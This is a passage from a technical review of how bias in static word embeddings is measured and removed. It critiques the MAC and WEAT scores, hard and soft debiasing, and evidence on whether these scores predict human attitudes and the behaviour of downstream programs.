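They conclude that, with word lists as short as these, there are usually "no strong reasons to claim the presence of systematic bias".

Male words are about as close to *nurse* and *secretary* as to *lawyer* and *soldier*. A low MAC for gender therefore does not necessarily reflect stereotypes, although there may be a stereotype too weak to stand out from the variation.

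The control words also supply the baseline that MAC lacks. Manzini and colleagues regarded an average similarity of 0.141 between religious words and stereotypes as bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak calculated how many individual cosines lie within that distance of zero on either side, and did the same for gender and race. Turned round, their figures give the share of cosines that are more extreme than the average supposed to show bias:

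| Word list | Limit | Neutral | Human | Different | Associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | ±0.141 | 44% | 45% | 57% | 64% |
| Race | ±0.108 | 54% | 33% | 61% | 67% |
| Gender | ±0.377 | 4% | 13% | 47% | 53% |

For religion and race, large shares of the neutral words exceed the limit, so a single cosine of that size is unremarkable. But an average of many cosines varies much less than a single one, so the table doesn't prove that an average of 0.141 is unremarkable. For gender, few control words reach the limit, but about half of the stereotype words do. If neutral cosines centre on zero, all three rows imply a standard deviation of about 0.18, more than twice the 0.08 in the null simulation of WEAT. The larger standard deviation doesn't change the effect size, which doesn't depend on scale, but it makes estimates for individual words less certain.

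### *Muslim*, *priest* and the other words

Differences between target words can be larger than differences between groups. For *muslim*, the closest attributes tend to be the ones that stereotype Muslims, followed by words from the other religions' stereotypes and then the control words. But *conservative*, from the Christian stereotype, is closer to *muslim* (a distance of 0.45) than *uneducated* is (0.52). For *priest*, the nearest attributes are human ones, and the rest show no clear order.

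Associations also differ between words for the same religion. The distance from *quran* to *dirty*, one of the words in the stereotype of Muslims, is 1.12, so the two vectors point slightly away from each other. A low average for Islam would come mainly from some of its words. A developer trying to prevent harm would need to know which ones, because a search engine is more likely to cause harm with queries about Muslims than with queries about the Quran.

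In other cases, all four kinds of attribute are close to a target word. MAC would count such a word as strongly biased, although the word is just as close to *breakfast* as to the stereotype. Some words are closer to another group's stereotype than to their own group's. At the level of individual words, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found noticeable differences only for gender, in Google News and Reddit. Some of the differences in Reddit went against the stereotype.

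Most results for individual words are imprecise because each word has only three or four associated attributes. If distances have a standard deviation of 0.2, a word needs 11 attributes for its own data to give an 89% interval of about ±0.1. The contrast between *muslim* and *priest* is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't measure precisely how much their associations in the embedding differ.

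### Overlapping intervals

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak judge whether two kinds of attribute differ by checking whether their intervals overlap. They call this a crude approximation, and its crudeness matters because many of their findings are that there is no difference.

The intervals for two means can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero. Suppose associated attributes have an estimated mean distance of 0.80 and different attributes have one of 0.86, each with a posterior standard deviation of 0.025. The 89% intervals run from 0.76 to 0.84 and from 0.82 to 0.90, so they overlap. If the estimates are independent, the difference of 0.06 has a standard deviation of 0.035, and its 89% interval runs from 0.003 to 0.117. This excludes zero, but someone applying the overlap rule would report no systematic difference. In a Bayesian analysis, the program already draws thousands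 of plausible values for each mean, so it only has to subtract one from the other in every draw and report the interval of the differences.

The model's structure makes the intervals more likely to overlap. A target word such as *she* may be close to many attributes of every kind because it is common. Comparing attributes within each word would cancel this out, but the model estimates each word's four means as if they were unrelated. If the target words' means for associated and different attributes had a correlation of 0.8, variation among target words would add more than twice as much uncertainty to the difference as it should. Allowing each word's four means to be correlated in the model would fix the problem.

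The results for flowers and insects are a useful check because people clearly find flowers more pleasant. Even for flowers and insects, the associated attributes are only slightly closer than neutral words. A real association can therefore produce only small differences in this model, so small differences for race or religion are not evidence that no association exists.

### Attribute words without effects of their own

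A different simplification makes the intervals too narrow. The model gives each target word its own means but includes no effects for individual attribute words, so, like WEAT's permutation test, it treats all the distances to one attribute word as separate evidence.

For religion, the associated mean draws on 55 distances from only 11 attribute words. If the attribute words differ in their general closeness to religious words with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over 11 of them leaves an uncertainty of 0.1 / √11 = 0.030, which the model leaves out. The variation among individual distances, which the model includes, adds 0.2 / √55 = 0.027. Added in quadrature, the two come to 0.040, so this part of the uncertainty should be about one and a half times as large as it is in the model.

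A stereotype word's general closeness cancels out when "associated" and "different" attributes are compared across all religions, because each word is "associated" for one religion and "different" for the other two. It doesn't cancel out in a comparison with the control words, or for a single target word such as *muslim*, whose "associated" and "different" attributes are separate sets of words.

Adding a term for each attribute word, estimated the same way as the target words' means, would deal with this. The predictive check can't show that the term is missing, because it only counts how many distances fall inside the intervals. That count can be right even if the errors all come from the same few words.

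### Whose neutral words?

The comparison with control words depends on the quality of the word lists, which Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak chose themselves. Their neutral list includes *eid*, *parable* and *epistles*, which are religious terms and poor controls for a study of religion. It also includes *despicable* and *damned*, some first names, abbreviations such as *approx* and *fri*, and the misspelling *literaly*. The human list contains *coalition*, *deaths* and *storage*. With more than 200 neutral words, a few bad ones won't change the average much, but a mismatch that affects the whole list is more serious.

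The gender stereotypes are job titles, such as *librarian*, *maid* and *firefighter*. Even in an embedding with no gender stereotypes, words like *he* and *aunt* would probably be closer to job titles than to *hydroxide*, because job titles also refer to people. The distances of 0.6 and 0.9 in the Reddit embedding may show only this. Better controls would be jobs that people don't associate with either gender, or words matched for frequency and part of speech. The different attributes come closest to such a control because they are also job titles, and compared with them, the gender stereotype almost disappears.

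### If someone needs one number

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that a single score is the wrong aim, though they expect the objection that engineers and reviewers want one. For anyone who must have one, they suggest the difference between the mean distance to human attributes and the mean distance to associated attributes, with some description of its uncertainty.

This contrast improves on MAC because it compares the stereotypes with ordinary words instead of with a theoretical distance of 1. But like MAC, it doesn't show whether each group is close to its own stereotype or to every stereotype. For gender in the Reddit embedding, the contrast would be about 0.3, which suggests a strong bias, even though male and female words are about as close to each other's stereotypes as to their own. The contrast is also one of the comparisons whose intervals are too narrow because attribute effects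 are missing.

A second contrast, between different and associated attributes, would be close to zero in the same embedding. Reporting both numbers, each with its own interval, would show that gender words are close to these job titles in general, and that the model gives little evidence that either gender's words are closer to that gender's jobs.

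## Judging whether debiasing worked

Researchers usually judge debiasing by calculating the same bias score before and after. Whether this comparison is fair depends on how the method moves the vectors, because some methods guarantee a perfect result for certain words regardless of what happens to the others.

### Hard and soft debiasing

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, introduced the two methods on which much later work builds. Both assume that a bias such as gender lies along one direction in the embedding, or a few directions, called the bias subspace. Hard debiasing starts with vectors of length 1 and has three steps:

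1. Find the bias subspace *B*. The researcher lists sets of words that differ mainly in gender, such as {*she*, *he*} and {*woman*, *man*}. The program subtracts each set's average from its words and finds the directions in which the remainders vary most, using principal component analysis.
2. Neutralize the words that should have no gender. Each one loses its component in the subspace, *w*_B, and the program scales the result back to length 1: *w*′ = (*w* − *w*_B) / ‖*w* − *w*_B‖.
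3. Equalize each set of gendered words, so that they differ only within the subspace. If μ is the set's average and ν = μ − μ_B is the part of it outside the subspace, each word becomes *w*′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × (*w*_B − μ_B) / ‖*w*_B − μ_B‖.

An invented embedding with two entries per vector shows the effect. *She* is (0.6, 0.8), *he* is (−0.6, 0.8) and *nurse* is (0.28, 0.96). *She* and *he* differ only in the first entry, so that entry is the gender direction. *Nurse* has a cosine of 0.94 with *she* and 0.60 with *he*. Neutralizing *nurse* gives (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.80 with both. Equalizing changes nothing here because *she* and *he* are already balanced.

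Real word pairs often aren't symmetric about zero on the gender direction. In the Google News vectors, *male* and *female* both lie on the female side, perhaps because people write *male nurse* but rarely *female nurse*. Subtracting μ_B, the pair's average component along the gender direction, puts the two words on opposite sides. Without this step, they would end up with identical vectors. Equalizing can also remove useful distinctions. For example, *grandfather* can be a verb meaning to exempt someone from a new rule, and equalizing removes this difference between *grandfather* and *grandmother*.

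Soft debiasing applies one linear transformation *T* to the whole vocabulary, chosen to minimize

‖(*TW*)ᵀ(*TW*) − *W*ᵀ*W*‖² + λ‖(*TN*)ᵀ(*TB*)‖²

Here *W* contains all the word vectors and *N* contains the vectors of the neutral words. The first term grows when similarities between words change, and the second grows with the component that neutral words still have in the subspace. A very large λ has the same effect on neutral words as neutralizing them. Bolukbasi and colleagues set λ to 0.2. Manzini and colleagues used the same value and extended the first step to sets of three or more words, such as {*church*, *synagogue*, *mosque*}.

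Schröder and colleagues prove with a counterexample that the first step of hard debiasing can pick the wrong direction. Suppose two female words lie at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male partners at (1, −2) and (1, 2). The pairs differ most along the second entry, but the female word has the higher value in one pair and the lower value in the other. The female word has the lower first entry in both pairs, and hard debiasing with one direction would leave that consistent difference in place. With two pairs of equal size, this happens only if their directions are more than 90 degrees apart. The gender pairs that Zhang and colleagues compared were typically about 60 degrees apart, so the problem is probably more serious for race and religion, where the words in a set differ in more ways.

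After hard debiasing, every neutralized word has the same cosine with both words of an equalized pair. If a WEAT uses such pairs as its attribute lists and neutralized words as its targets, every association score is zero. The algebra guarantees this, even if every other trace of the stereotype survived. The effect size *d* is undefined, and a program that calculates it anyway will divide one rounding error by another. George and colleagues warn more generally that using the same words to debias and to measure makes it easy to overestimate success.

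### The rise in MAC

Manzini and colleagues calculated MAC for their Reddit embedding before and after each method:

| Topic | Original | Hard-debiased | Soft-debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All six debiased scores are closer to 1, and the researchers concluded that bias had decreased. Oddly, soft debiasing has a higher MAC than hard debiasing for gender and race, even though it is supposed to be the gentler method and Bolukbasi and colleagues found it less effective at removing stereotyped analogies.

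A more basic problem is that MAC's target words for gender and religion are the same words that hard debiasing equalizes, and differences between the groups cancel out in MAC's average both before and after debiasing. In the *nurse* example, the average cosine with *she* and *he* rises from 0.77 to 0.80, so MAC falls from 0.23 to 0.20. By MAC, the embedding has become more biased, although hard debiasing has removed the whole difference between the genders.

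The higher scores for gender and religion must therefore have another source. If the vectors started with length 1 and the program neutralized the attribute words, the only possible source is μ_B, the groups' average component in the bias subspace. The female lean of both *male* and *female* in Google News is an example. Removing this shared component can be worthwhile, but most readers wouldn't take it to mean removing a stereotype about one group.

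### Changes for each group and word

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied their hierarchical model to the hard-debiased Reddit vectors. They again compared stereotypes of a word's own group (associated) and of other groups (different) with the human and neutral control words.

For gender, the associated and different attributes moved together, so their relative positions hardly changed. The only gender word with a major change was *hers*.

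For religion, debiasing moved the averages for all four kinds of words close to where the neutral words had been. This included the human control words, which had needed no correction. For *christian* and *jew*, it reversed the order of associated and different attributes. For *muslim*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found no improvement.

For race, the averages for associated and different attributes became similar, but mainly because of large shifts for *asian* and *asia*. Most other words kept roughly the same pattern as before.

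They also repeated their count of cosines within the limits implied by the original MAC, such as ±0.141 for religion. If debiasing weakened the stereotypes, more of the associated cosines should fall within the limits afterwards, and the control words should stay where they were:

| Word list | Neutral | Human | Different | Associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 56% → 59% | 55% → 59% | 43% → 63% | 36% → 63% |
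| Gender | 96% → 96% | 87% → 92% | 53% → 51% | 47% → 51% |
| Race | 46% → 48% | 67% → 55% | 39% → 36% | 33% → 38% |

Only religion shows a large change in the stereotype words. For gender, the shares hardly changed, even though MAC rose from 0.623 to 0.700. For race, the biggest change is in the human control words, such as *breakfast* and *swimming*. Their cosines with the race words became more extreme, a side effect that MAC can't detect.

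Equalizing could explain the strange results for religion, though Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak do not discuss this explanation. It gives *jew*, *christian* and *muslim* the same cosine with any neutralized attribute, such as *terrorist*. If their shared position is closer to the words that stereotype Muslims than to the other two lists, *muslim* would look unchanged, because its own stereotype would still be the closest. For *christian* and *jew*, the closest stereotype would now be another religion's, which reverses their order.

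The shares in the table fit this explanation. If all the words in a set have the same cosine with each attribute, the associated and different shares must be equal after debiasing. The two shares are equal for religion (63%) and gender (51%) but differ slightly for race. The race sets overlap (*asian* is in three of them), so equalizing one set can partly undo the equalizing of another.

If this is right, *muslim* is no closer to *terrorist* than *christian* is in the debiased embedding. This equality may have come partly from moving the words for the other two religions towards the stereotype. To find out, a researcher would have to compare each attribute's cosines with all three religion words before and after debiasing. Neither MAC nor the averages for associated and different attributes show whether this happened.

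### Stereotyped words that stay together

Hard debiasing deals with the relation between neutral words and gendered ones. It does much less to the relations among neutral words. If two words have a cosine of *c* and gender components of *g*₁ and *g*₂, their cosine after neutralizing is:

*c*′ = (*c* − *g*₁*g*₂) / √((1 − *g*₁²)(1 − *g*₂²))

Debiasing can remove the link between *nurse* and *she* and still leave *nurse* about as close to *receptionist* as before. If two words have a cosine of 0.6 and gender components of 0.3 each, removing those components lowers the cosine to 0.56. In the Google News vectors, the gender components of 327 occupations have an average size of only 0.08, and removing components that small would lower the cosine from 0.6 to 0.597.

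Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of this problem and called it indirect bias. They calculated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*. A share this large is possible if the two words have little else in common. After hard debiasing, *receptionist* moved down the list of words closer to *softball* than to *football*, and *infielder* moved up. The researchers considered this promising but pointed out that nobody knows how much of such a similarity really comes from gender.

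Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of the old pattern remained. They examined the hard-debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe that Zhao and colleagues had trained to concentrate gender in a single entry, which users can then drop. Their procedure was:

1. Remove words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother* and *queen*.
2. Rank the remaining words by how far they lean towards *he* or *she* in the original vectors.
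3. Take the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words, and let a clustering program divide their debiased vectors into two groups without seeing the labels.
4. Take the 5,000 most biased words, train a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict which way they leaned, and test it on the other 4,000.
5. Count the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours, and compare this count with the word's original bias.

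The first value in each cell below is for ordinary vectors and the second for debiased ones. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Test | Hard-debiased word2vec | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the two clusters | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation of neighbours with original bias | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
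| The same correlation for professions | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

Debiasing weakened every one of these patterns but removed none of them. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that it mostly hides gender bias.

They also ran three WEATs on each of the two embeddings, comparing careers with family, mathematics with the arts, and science with the arts. All three tests used first names to represent gender, because the debiasing methods had handled gendered words such as *girl* and *brother* well. All six results were still significant, with *p*-values from almost 0 to 0.047. This is a point in WEAT's favour, since it detected the remaining stereotypes once the test used names instead of those gendered words.

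### Whether the clusters are evidence of bias

Schröder and colleagues reject the clustering results as evidence against cosine-based scores and offer two other explanations. The debiasing may have been incomplete, since removing bias relative to one set of word pairs does not guarantee removing it relative to others. Or the clusters may reflect relations unrelated to gender, such as types of occupation that happen to coincide with gender stereotypes.

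The second explanation is plausible for the clustering test, which uses the most extreme words in the vocabulary. The highest-ranked female-leaning words include *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and the male-leaning ones include *rookie* and *training camp*. Any good embedding should keep infant care apart from professional sport. George and colleagues make the related point that a word's stereotype is partly predictable from its ordinary meaning. It is therefore unclear how widely an unbiased embedding should scatter these words, or how far the clustering accuracy should fall from 92.5%.

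The pattern the classifier found could still cause harm, because a program that sorts people or texts can learn to use it whether it comes from gender or from topic. The experiment shows that the vectors still contain information about the old gender lean, which refutes the claim that debiasing made them neutral, but it doesn't show how much of that information is stereotype.

A test by George and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. It runs WEAT on pairs of categories that are both stereotyped by gender but contain no gendered words, such as professions and adjectives. For example, *engineer* and *handsome* are stereotypically masculine, and *sentimental* is stereotypically feminine. There is no common stereotype that engineers are more handsome than sentimental, so if *engineer* is closer to *handsome* than to *sentimental*, gender is a likely reason. Zero is a reasonable target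 for this test, unlike for the clustering test, although the choice of adjectives still matters.

Manzini and colleagues repeated the neighbour test on their own vectors and acknowledged that removing the bias component did not eliminate what they call "cluster bias". Enlarging the subspace weakened the relationship between a word's original bias and its neighbours. In their conclusions, they treat the MAC scores as success, although the paper also contains evidence of remaining bias.

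### How many directions to remove

Because removing one direction may not be enough, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, removed more from GloVe, word2vec and FastText, another static embedding. The first principal component explained about 48% of the variation among gender pairs, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. They removed these components cumulatively and, in a separate experiment, one at a time.

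Direct bias is the average size of neutral words' projections onto the gender direction. Removing the first component brought it close to zero in all three embeddings, which is unsurprising because that component either is the gender direction or lies close to it. As the team removed more components, WEAT fell more slowly and unevenly, rose at some steps, and behaved differently in each embedding. Removing any single component had little effect on WEAT. Kresin and colleagues infer that the associations WEAT measures are spread over many directions.

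They measured the damage in two ways. The first was the average distance between a word's old and new vectors. For each word, this distance is the square root of the sum of its squared positions along the *k* removed components, so removing more components can only increase it. The second was the share of a word's nearest neighbours that stayed the same, which fell overall. This is a better test of lost meaning, but some neighbours should change. If gender is the only reason that *nurse* is near *hairdresser*, a successful method should separate them.

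### What debiasing does to meaning

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that hard debiasing caused almost no loss of meaning. Scores on two word-similarity benchmarks went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0. Crowdworkers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies for *she* and *he* to be stereotyped before debiasing and 6% afterward.

Averages over a whole benchmark can hide losses in some areas. Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, tested Japanese vectors by finding the original word nearest to each debiased vector and using a language model to assign that word to one of five news categories. The effect of debiasing differed greatly among the categories. They therefore subtract only a fraction θ of the gender component, with a different θ for each category, so that users can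 decide how much bias to accept in return for accuracy.

Manzini and colleagues also tested their vectors on language tasks, but some of their figures can't be right. For recognizing names in text, they report an F1 score of 0.9971 for the original religion vectors and a gain of 0.0103 from hard debiasing, which would bring the score to 1.0074, above F1's maximum of 1. The losses of up to 0.035 they report for labelling parts of speech are at least possible.

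Some studies measure only whether debiasing preserves meaning. In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias*, Kocadag, Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) debiased combinations of gender and race, which they represented by adding two words' vectors or joining them end to end. Neighbourhoods stayed largely coherent, and the methods differed in how well they preserved analogies. These tests show that the vectors are still usable, but they don't show whether stereotypes about Black women, for instance, have weakened. Kocadag and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed measure of such combined biases in static embeddings.

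### A before-and-after protocol

The problems above suggest a procedure with five parts:

1. Before debiasing, set aside target and attribute words that the method will not use to find the subspace or to equalize. First names can replace gendered nouns, for example.
2. Add control words that match the attributes in frequency and part of speech.
3. Report each group's raw mean cosines with the stereotype words and the control words, before and after.
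4. Calculate the change for each target word, with an interval.
5. Test for lost meaning, both on a general benchmark and on the words that the method was meant to help.

If the aim is to stop a program from recovering group membership, the procedure also needs a classifier test like Gonen and Goldberg's. If the method retrains the embedding, the original and debiased versions each need several training runs.

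In an invented example, a researcher debiases an embedding that associates three regional groups with laziness. The test uses six target words, eight stereotype words such as *idle*, and eight control words such as *tall*, none of which were used in the debiasing. A target word's excess is its mean cosine with the stereotype words minus its mean cosine with the control words.

| Target word | Stereotype words | Control words | Excess | Change in excess (95% interval) |
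|---|---|---|---|---|
| *northerner* | 0.25 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.05 | 0.19 → 0.05 | −0.14 (−0.19 to −0.09) |
| *northerners* | 0.23 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.05 | −0.12 (−0.17 to −0.07) |
| *southerner* | 0.21 → 0.08 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.04 | −0.12 (−0.17 to −0.07) |
| *southerners* | 0.19 → 0.08 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.14 → 0.04 | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.05) |
| *islander* | 0.17 → 0.22 | 0.06 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 | +0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) |
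| *islanders* | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.06 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.15 | +0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) |

The average cosine with the stereotype words falls from 0.20 to 0.13, so MAC rises from 0.80 to 0.87. The method has worked by the standard Manzini and colleagues used. But the islanders, who were the least stereotyped group, are now the most stereotyped. The largest difference in average excess between two groups has also grown, from 0.08 to 0.12.

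WEAT is misleading in a different way. With the stereotype and control words as its attribute lists, the effect size *d* for northerners and southerners rises from 1.66 to the maximum of 2, although both groups' associations have weakened and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.03 to 0.01. This happens because *d* depends on how much scores vary within each group, and those scores have become identical. A test of northerners against islanders does reveal a problem, because *d* goes from 1.94 to −1.98, but reporting only absolute values would hide the change of sign.

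The intervals are based on each word pair's new cosine minus its old one, a subtraction that removes stable differences between attribute words, such as *idle* being close to every group. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.05 within each list, the difference between two averages of eight has a standard error of 0.025, and the 95% interval is about ±0.054. The islanders' intervals only just exclude zero. The rows for *islander* and *islanders* also aren't independent evidence, because the two words have similar vectors and the test compares them with the same attributes. A researcher should repeat the test with other words for islanders before concluding that the method harms them, but the table already rules out a claim that it helped every group.

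The control cosines fell by only 0.01, so the improvement for northerners and southerners is not just the result of a general drop in cosines across the embedding. But the controls can't show whether the target words kept their meaning. Suppose the cosine between *northerner* and *north* stays at 0.55, while the cosine between *islander* and *island* falls from 0.60 to 0.35. The method has then weakened an accurate association for islanders while strengthening the stereotype, and a benchmark of ordinary word pairs probably wouldn't detect this change.

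## What the scores predict about people and about systems

A bias score discards information, but it can still be useful if it predicts something outside the embedding. Researchers have tested whether WEAT predicts how people respond in psychological experiments and whether it predicts how programs treat different groups. It predicts people's responses much better than it predicts how programs treat groups.

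### Attitudes towards 95 pairs of concepts

The ten standard tests are too few to show whether higher WEAT scores go with stronger human biases. Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, used 95 IATs instead, with about 200,000 responses. Each IAT compared how positively people respond to two concepts, such as dogs and cats, astrology and science, or Denzel Washington and Tom Cruise. The researchers averaged the responses to each IAT and tried to predict the averages from word2vec vectors trained on news articles:

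| Method | Share of variance explained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT with the IAT's own positive and negative words | 13% | 0.36 |
| WEAT with thousands of positive and negative words | 20% | 0.45 |
| Valence estimation model | 26% | 0.51 |

The valence estimation model starts from people's ratings of how pleasant 13,915 words are. A regression learns to predict these ratings from the words' vectors and then estimates a rating for each of the two concepts compared in an IAT. The score is the difference between the two estimates.

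This model is still a single-number method. WEAT measures where words lie along a line from the average unpleasant word to the average pleasant one, and the regression mainly finds a better line. The results also support averaging over long attribute lists, since WEAT did poorly with only the ten most positive and ten most negative words and improved as the lists grew.

A correlation of 0.36 is useful for research but weak for prediction. Knowing the WEAT score reduces the typical error in predicting an IAT average by about 7%, and the valence model reduces it by 14%. The valence model explained 55% of the variance when people had sorted words, but only 12% when they had sorted pictures. The model also wrongly rated Pepsi above Coke, perhaps because *coke* is also a drug and a fuel.

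Bhatia and Walasek used the gap between the two concepts' average associations. They did not divide it by the standard deviation, because that obscured the differences between tests. None of this is therefore evidence for the effect size *d*.

MAC can't predict whether people prefer dogs or cats because it doesn't show which target word is close to which attribute. Calculating a separate MAC for each animal with each attribute list, then subtracting, would fix this, but the result would be WEAT's gap.

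The vectors also contain information missing from people's own reports. Participants' stated preferences explained 24% of the variance in the IAT averages, and adding the valence model raised this to 41%. The model predicted stated attitudes less well. Only three of 11 such measures were significantly related to it, and the strongest relationship was with what participants believed their culture thinks of the two concepts.

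Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, found that biases in embeddings closely match survey answers on average. Their surveys asked what people believe about certain kinds of people, so this result need not conflict with the weak results for stated attitudes. Text may record a culture's shared beliefs about a group better than it records how much individuals say they like that group.

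### One score per language, region or decade

Social scientists often need one number for each of many languages or periods, and a rough one may be enough. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* calculated WEAT scores for 82 languages using Wikipedia and for 75 languages using web text. It concluded that gender stereotypes are stronger in richer and more individualistic countries.

Such a study can be informative even when the scores are noisy. Suppose, for example, that the true strength of a stereotype has a correlation of 0.6 with national wealth across 80 languages, but half the variance in the scores is random error. The expected correlation between the scores and wealth falls to 0.42, with a 95% interval from about 0.23 to 0.59. The relationship is still easy to detect, even though the scores are too noisy to rank two similar languages.

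This defence works only if the errors are unrelated to wealth. Richer countries' languages may have more text online, and vectors trained on more text are less noisy. Noise increases the spread within WEAT's word lists, which lowers *d*. A study of this kind therefore has to rule out the possibility that two languages with equally strong stereotypes get different scores because one has a larger Wikipedia.

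van Loon and colleagues traced an error of this type to the rarity of Black names in tweets from some US metropolitan areas. The usual controls for poverty, education and population had hardly changed WEAT's relationship with local IAT scores (0.22 instead of 0.23), so a researcher who stopped there would have considered the result robust.

Translation can also distort comparisons between languages. In the Spanish version of WEAT, nearly all the nouns for both science and art are grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. Its list of names also includes *Amy*, which is uncommon in Spanish-speaking countries and sounds upper-class there.

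A match between embeddings and people's attitudes across many topics doesn't by itself validate comparisons over time. *Echoes of Culture* (Charlesworth, Morehouse, Rouduri and Cunningham, 2024) compared embeddings with the attitudes of about 100,000 English-speaking Americans towards 55 topics, such as rich and poor people or love and money. Modern English text was strongly related to implicit attitudes but not to explicit ones. The link to implicit attitudes also held for two centuries of books and for most of 53 other languages, although Charlesworth told SciTechDaily that it varied between languages.

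This is good evidence that embeddings capture lasting cultural associations. But if embeddings of books from the 1800s predict the attitudes of people today, they do so through associations that have changed little. The finding therefore can't show that a rise in the score from one decade to the next reflects a change in attitudes.

Historical comparisons need evidence from the period itself. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* compares embeddings of American text with census data. Changes in the embeddings closely followed changes in the population and in who did which jobs, which supports using one score per decade to trace a broad trend. But the score can't show which group's associations moved, as *ML-EAT* found in its study of mathematics and the arts. Employment figures also don't measure prejudice directly.

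### Bias in programs that use the vectors

WEAT and MAC are intrinsic measures because they are calculated from the vectors alone. Extrinsic measures assess the behaviour of a system that uses the vectors. Debiasing researchers often assume that lowering intrinsic bias also lowers extrinsic bias.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption on hundreds of trained models. They used two embedding methods, word2vec and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from shorter strings of letters. The vectors went into programs for two tasks:

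- *Coreference resolution*, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers did this only in English and measured whether the program made more errors when a sentence contradicted a gender stereotype about jobs.
- *Hate speech detection*, in English and Spanish. They compared performance on tweets attacking women with performance on other tweets and, in Spanish, did the same for migrants.

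To get embeddings with different amounts of bias, the team weakened the stereotypes in some and strengthened them in others. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, either stereotyped sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" or sentences that went against the stereotype. The other moved the finished vectors, for example by pushing *she* and *housekeeper* apart or pulling them together. After each change, they recalculated *d*, trained the program on the new vectors and measured the gap between groups in precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's positive decisions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds.

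With eight combinations of a task and a WEAT test, two embedding methods and two performance measures, they had 32 relationships to examine. If WEAT were a dependable guide to bias in programs, all 32 should have been clearly positive. The team describes the results in words and scatterplots:

| Task and bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation for precision and recall | No significant correlation |
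| English hate speech, gender | No overall correlation | No overall correlation |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | No correlation | Moderate negative correlation for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | No overall correlation | No overall correlation |

The overall result for English hate speech combines two opposite patterns. Lower WEAT scores went with smaller gaps in recall when the researchers adjusted the vectors after training, but with larger gaps when they changed the training text. A developer who relied on WEAT could therefore have made the program fairer or less fair, depending on the debiasing method.

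Even before debiasing, the choice of embedding method could reverse the bias. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

Coreference is the task where WEAT had the best chance of predicting a program's behaviour, because both the test and the program concern gender and jobs. Hate speech has much less to do with whether words for women are close to *marriage* or *poetry*, so a WEAT built from words used in abuse might do better. The study also tested only *d*, which can stay the same when every association becomes weaker. The raw gap might be a better predictor, but that needs its own test. Even if both changes improved prediction, they wouldn't support the many debiasing papers that report *d* on the standard word lists as evidence of progress.

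The results come from static embeddings. For contextual models, van Loon and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Silva, Tambwekar and Gombolay found that WEAT poorly predicted bias measured in other ways.

### Why a program can ignore a change in the vectors

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), whose work *ML-EAT* summarizes, reply that researchers shouldn't expect the two kinds of measure to agree, because how strongly a model associates a group with a stereotype can vary independently of how well it performs for that group.

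Debiasing word vectors may not change how much gender affects a program that uses them. Suppose a program multiplies the gender component of a word's vector by a weight learned in training. If the component is 0.3 and the weight is 2, gender adds 0.6 to the output. After debiasing reduces the component to 0.1, retraining can raise the weight to 6 if gender helps the program fit its training examples, and gender again adds 0.6. Training methods often discourage very large weights, which limits how far a program can compensate. Another program might give the component a weight of zero, so that even a strongly biased vector has no effect, and the vectors alone don't reveal which weight a program uses.

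Performance gaps also have causes that WEAT doesn't measure. In Spanish, the programs detected hate speech against women much better than hate speech against migrants. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that the attacks on women may contain clearer markers, such as specific slurs.

The argument from independence is much weaker for similarity search, where a program ranks documents by their cosine similarity to a query. No later step learns to ignore or amplify a difference, so bias in the cosines directly changes the ranking. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit by Wilson and Caliskan (2024) in which embedding models retrieved résumés for job openings. The models favoured résumés with white-associated names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men fared worst.

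A given difference in cosine changes a document's search rank more when the other documents' cosines are closer together. Suppose the cosines between 1,000 résumés and a job description are roughly normally distributed, and changing the name on one résumé raises its cosine by 0.01. A résumé in 500th place would move up to about 309th if the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.02, but only to about 460th if the standard deviation is 0.10.

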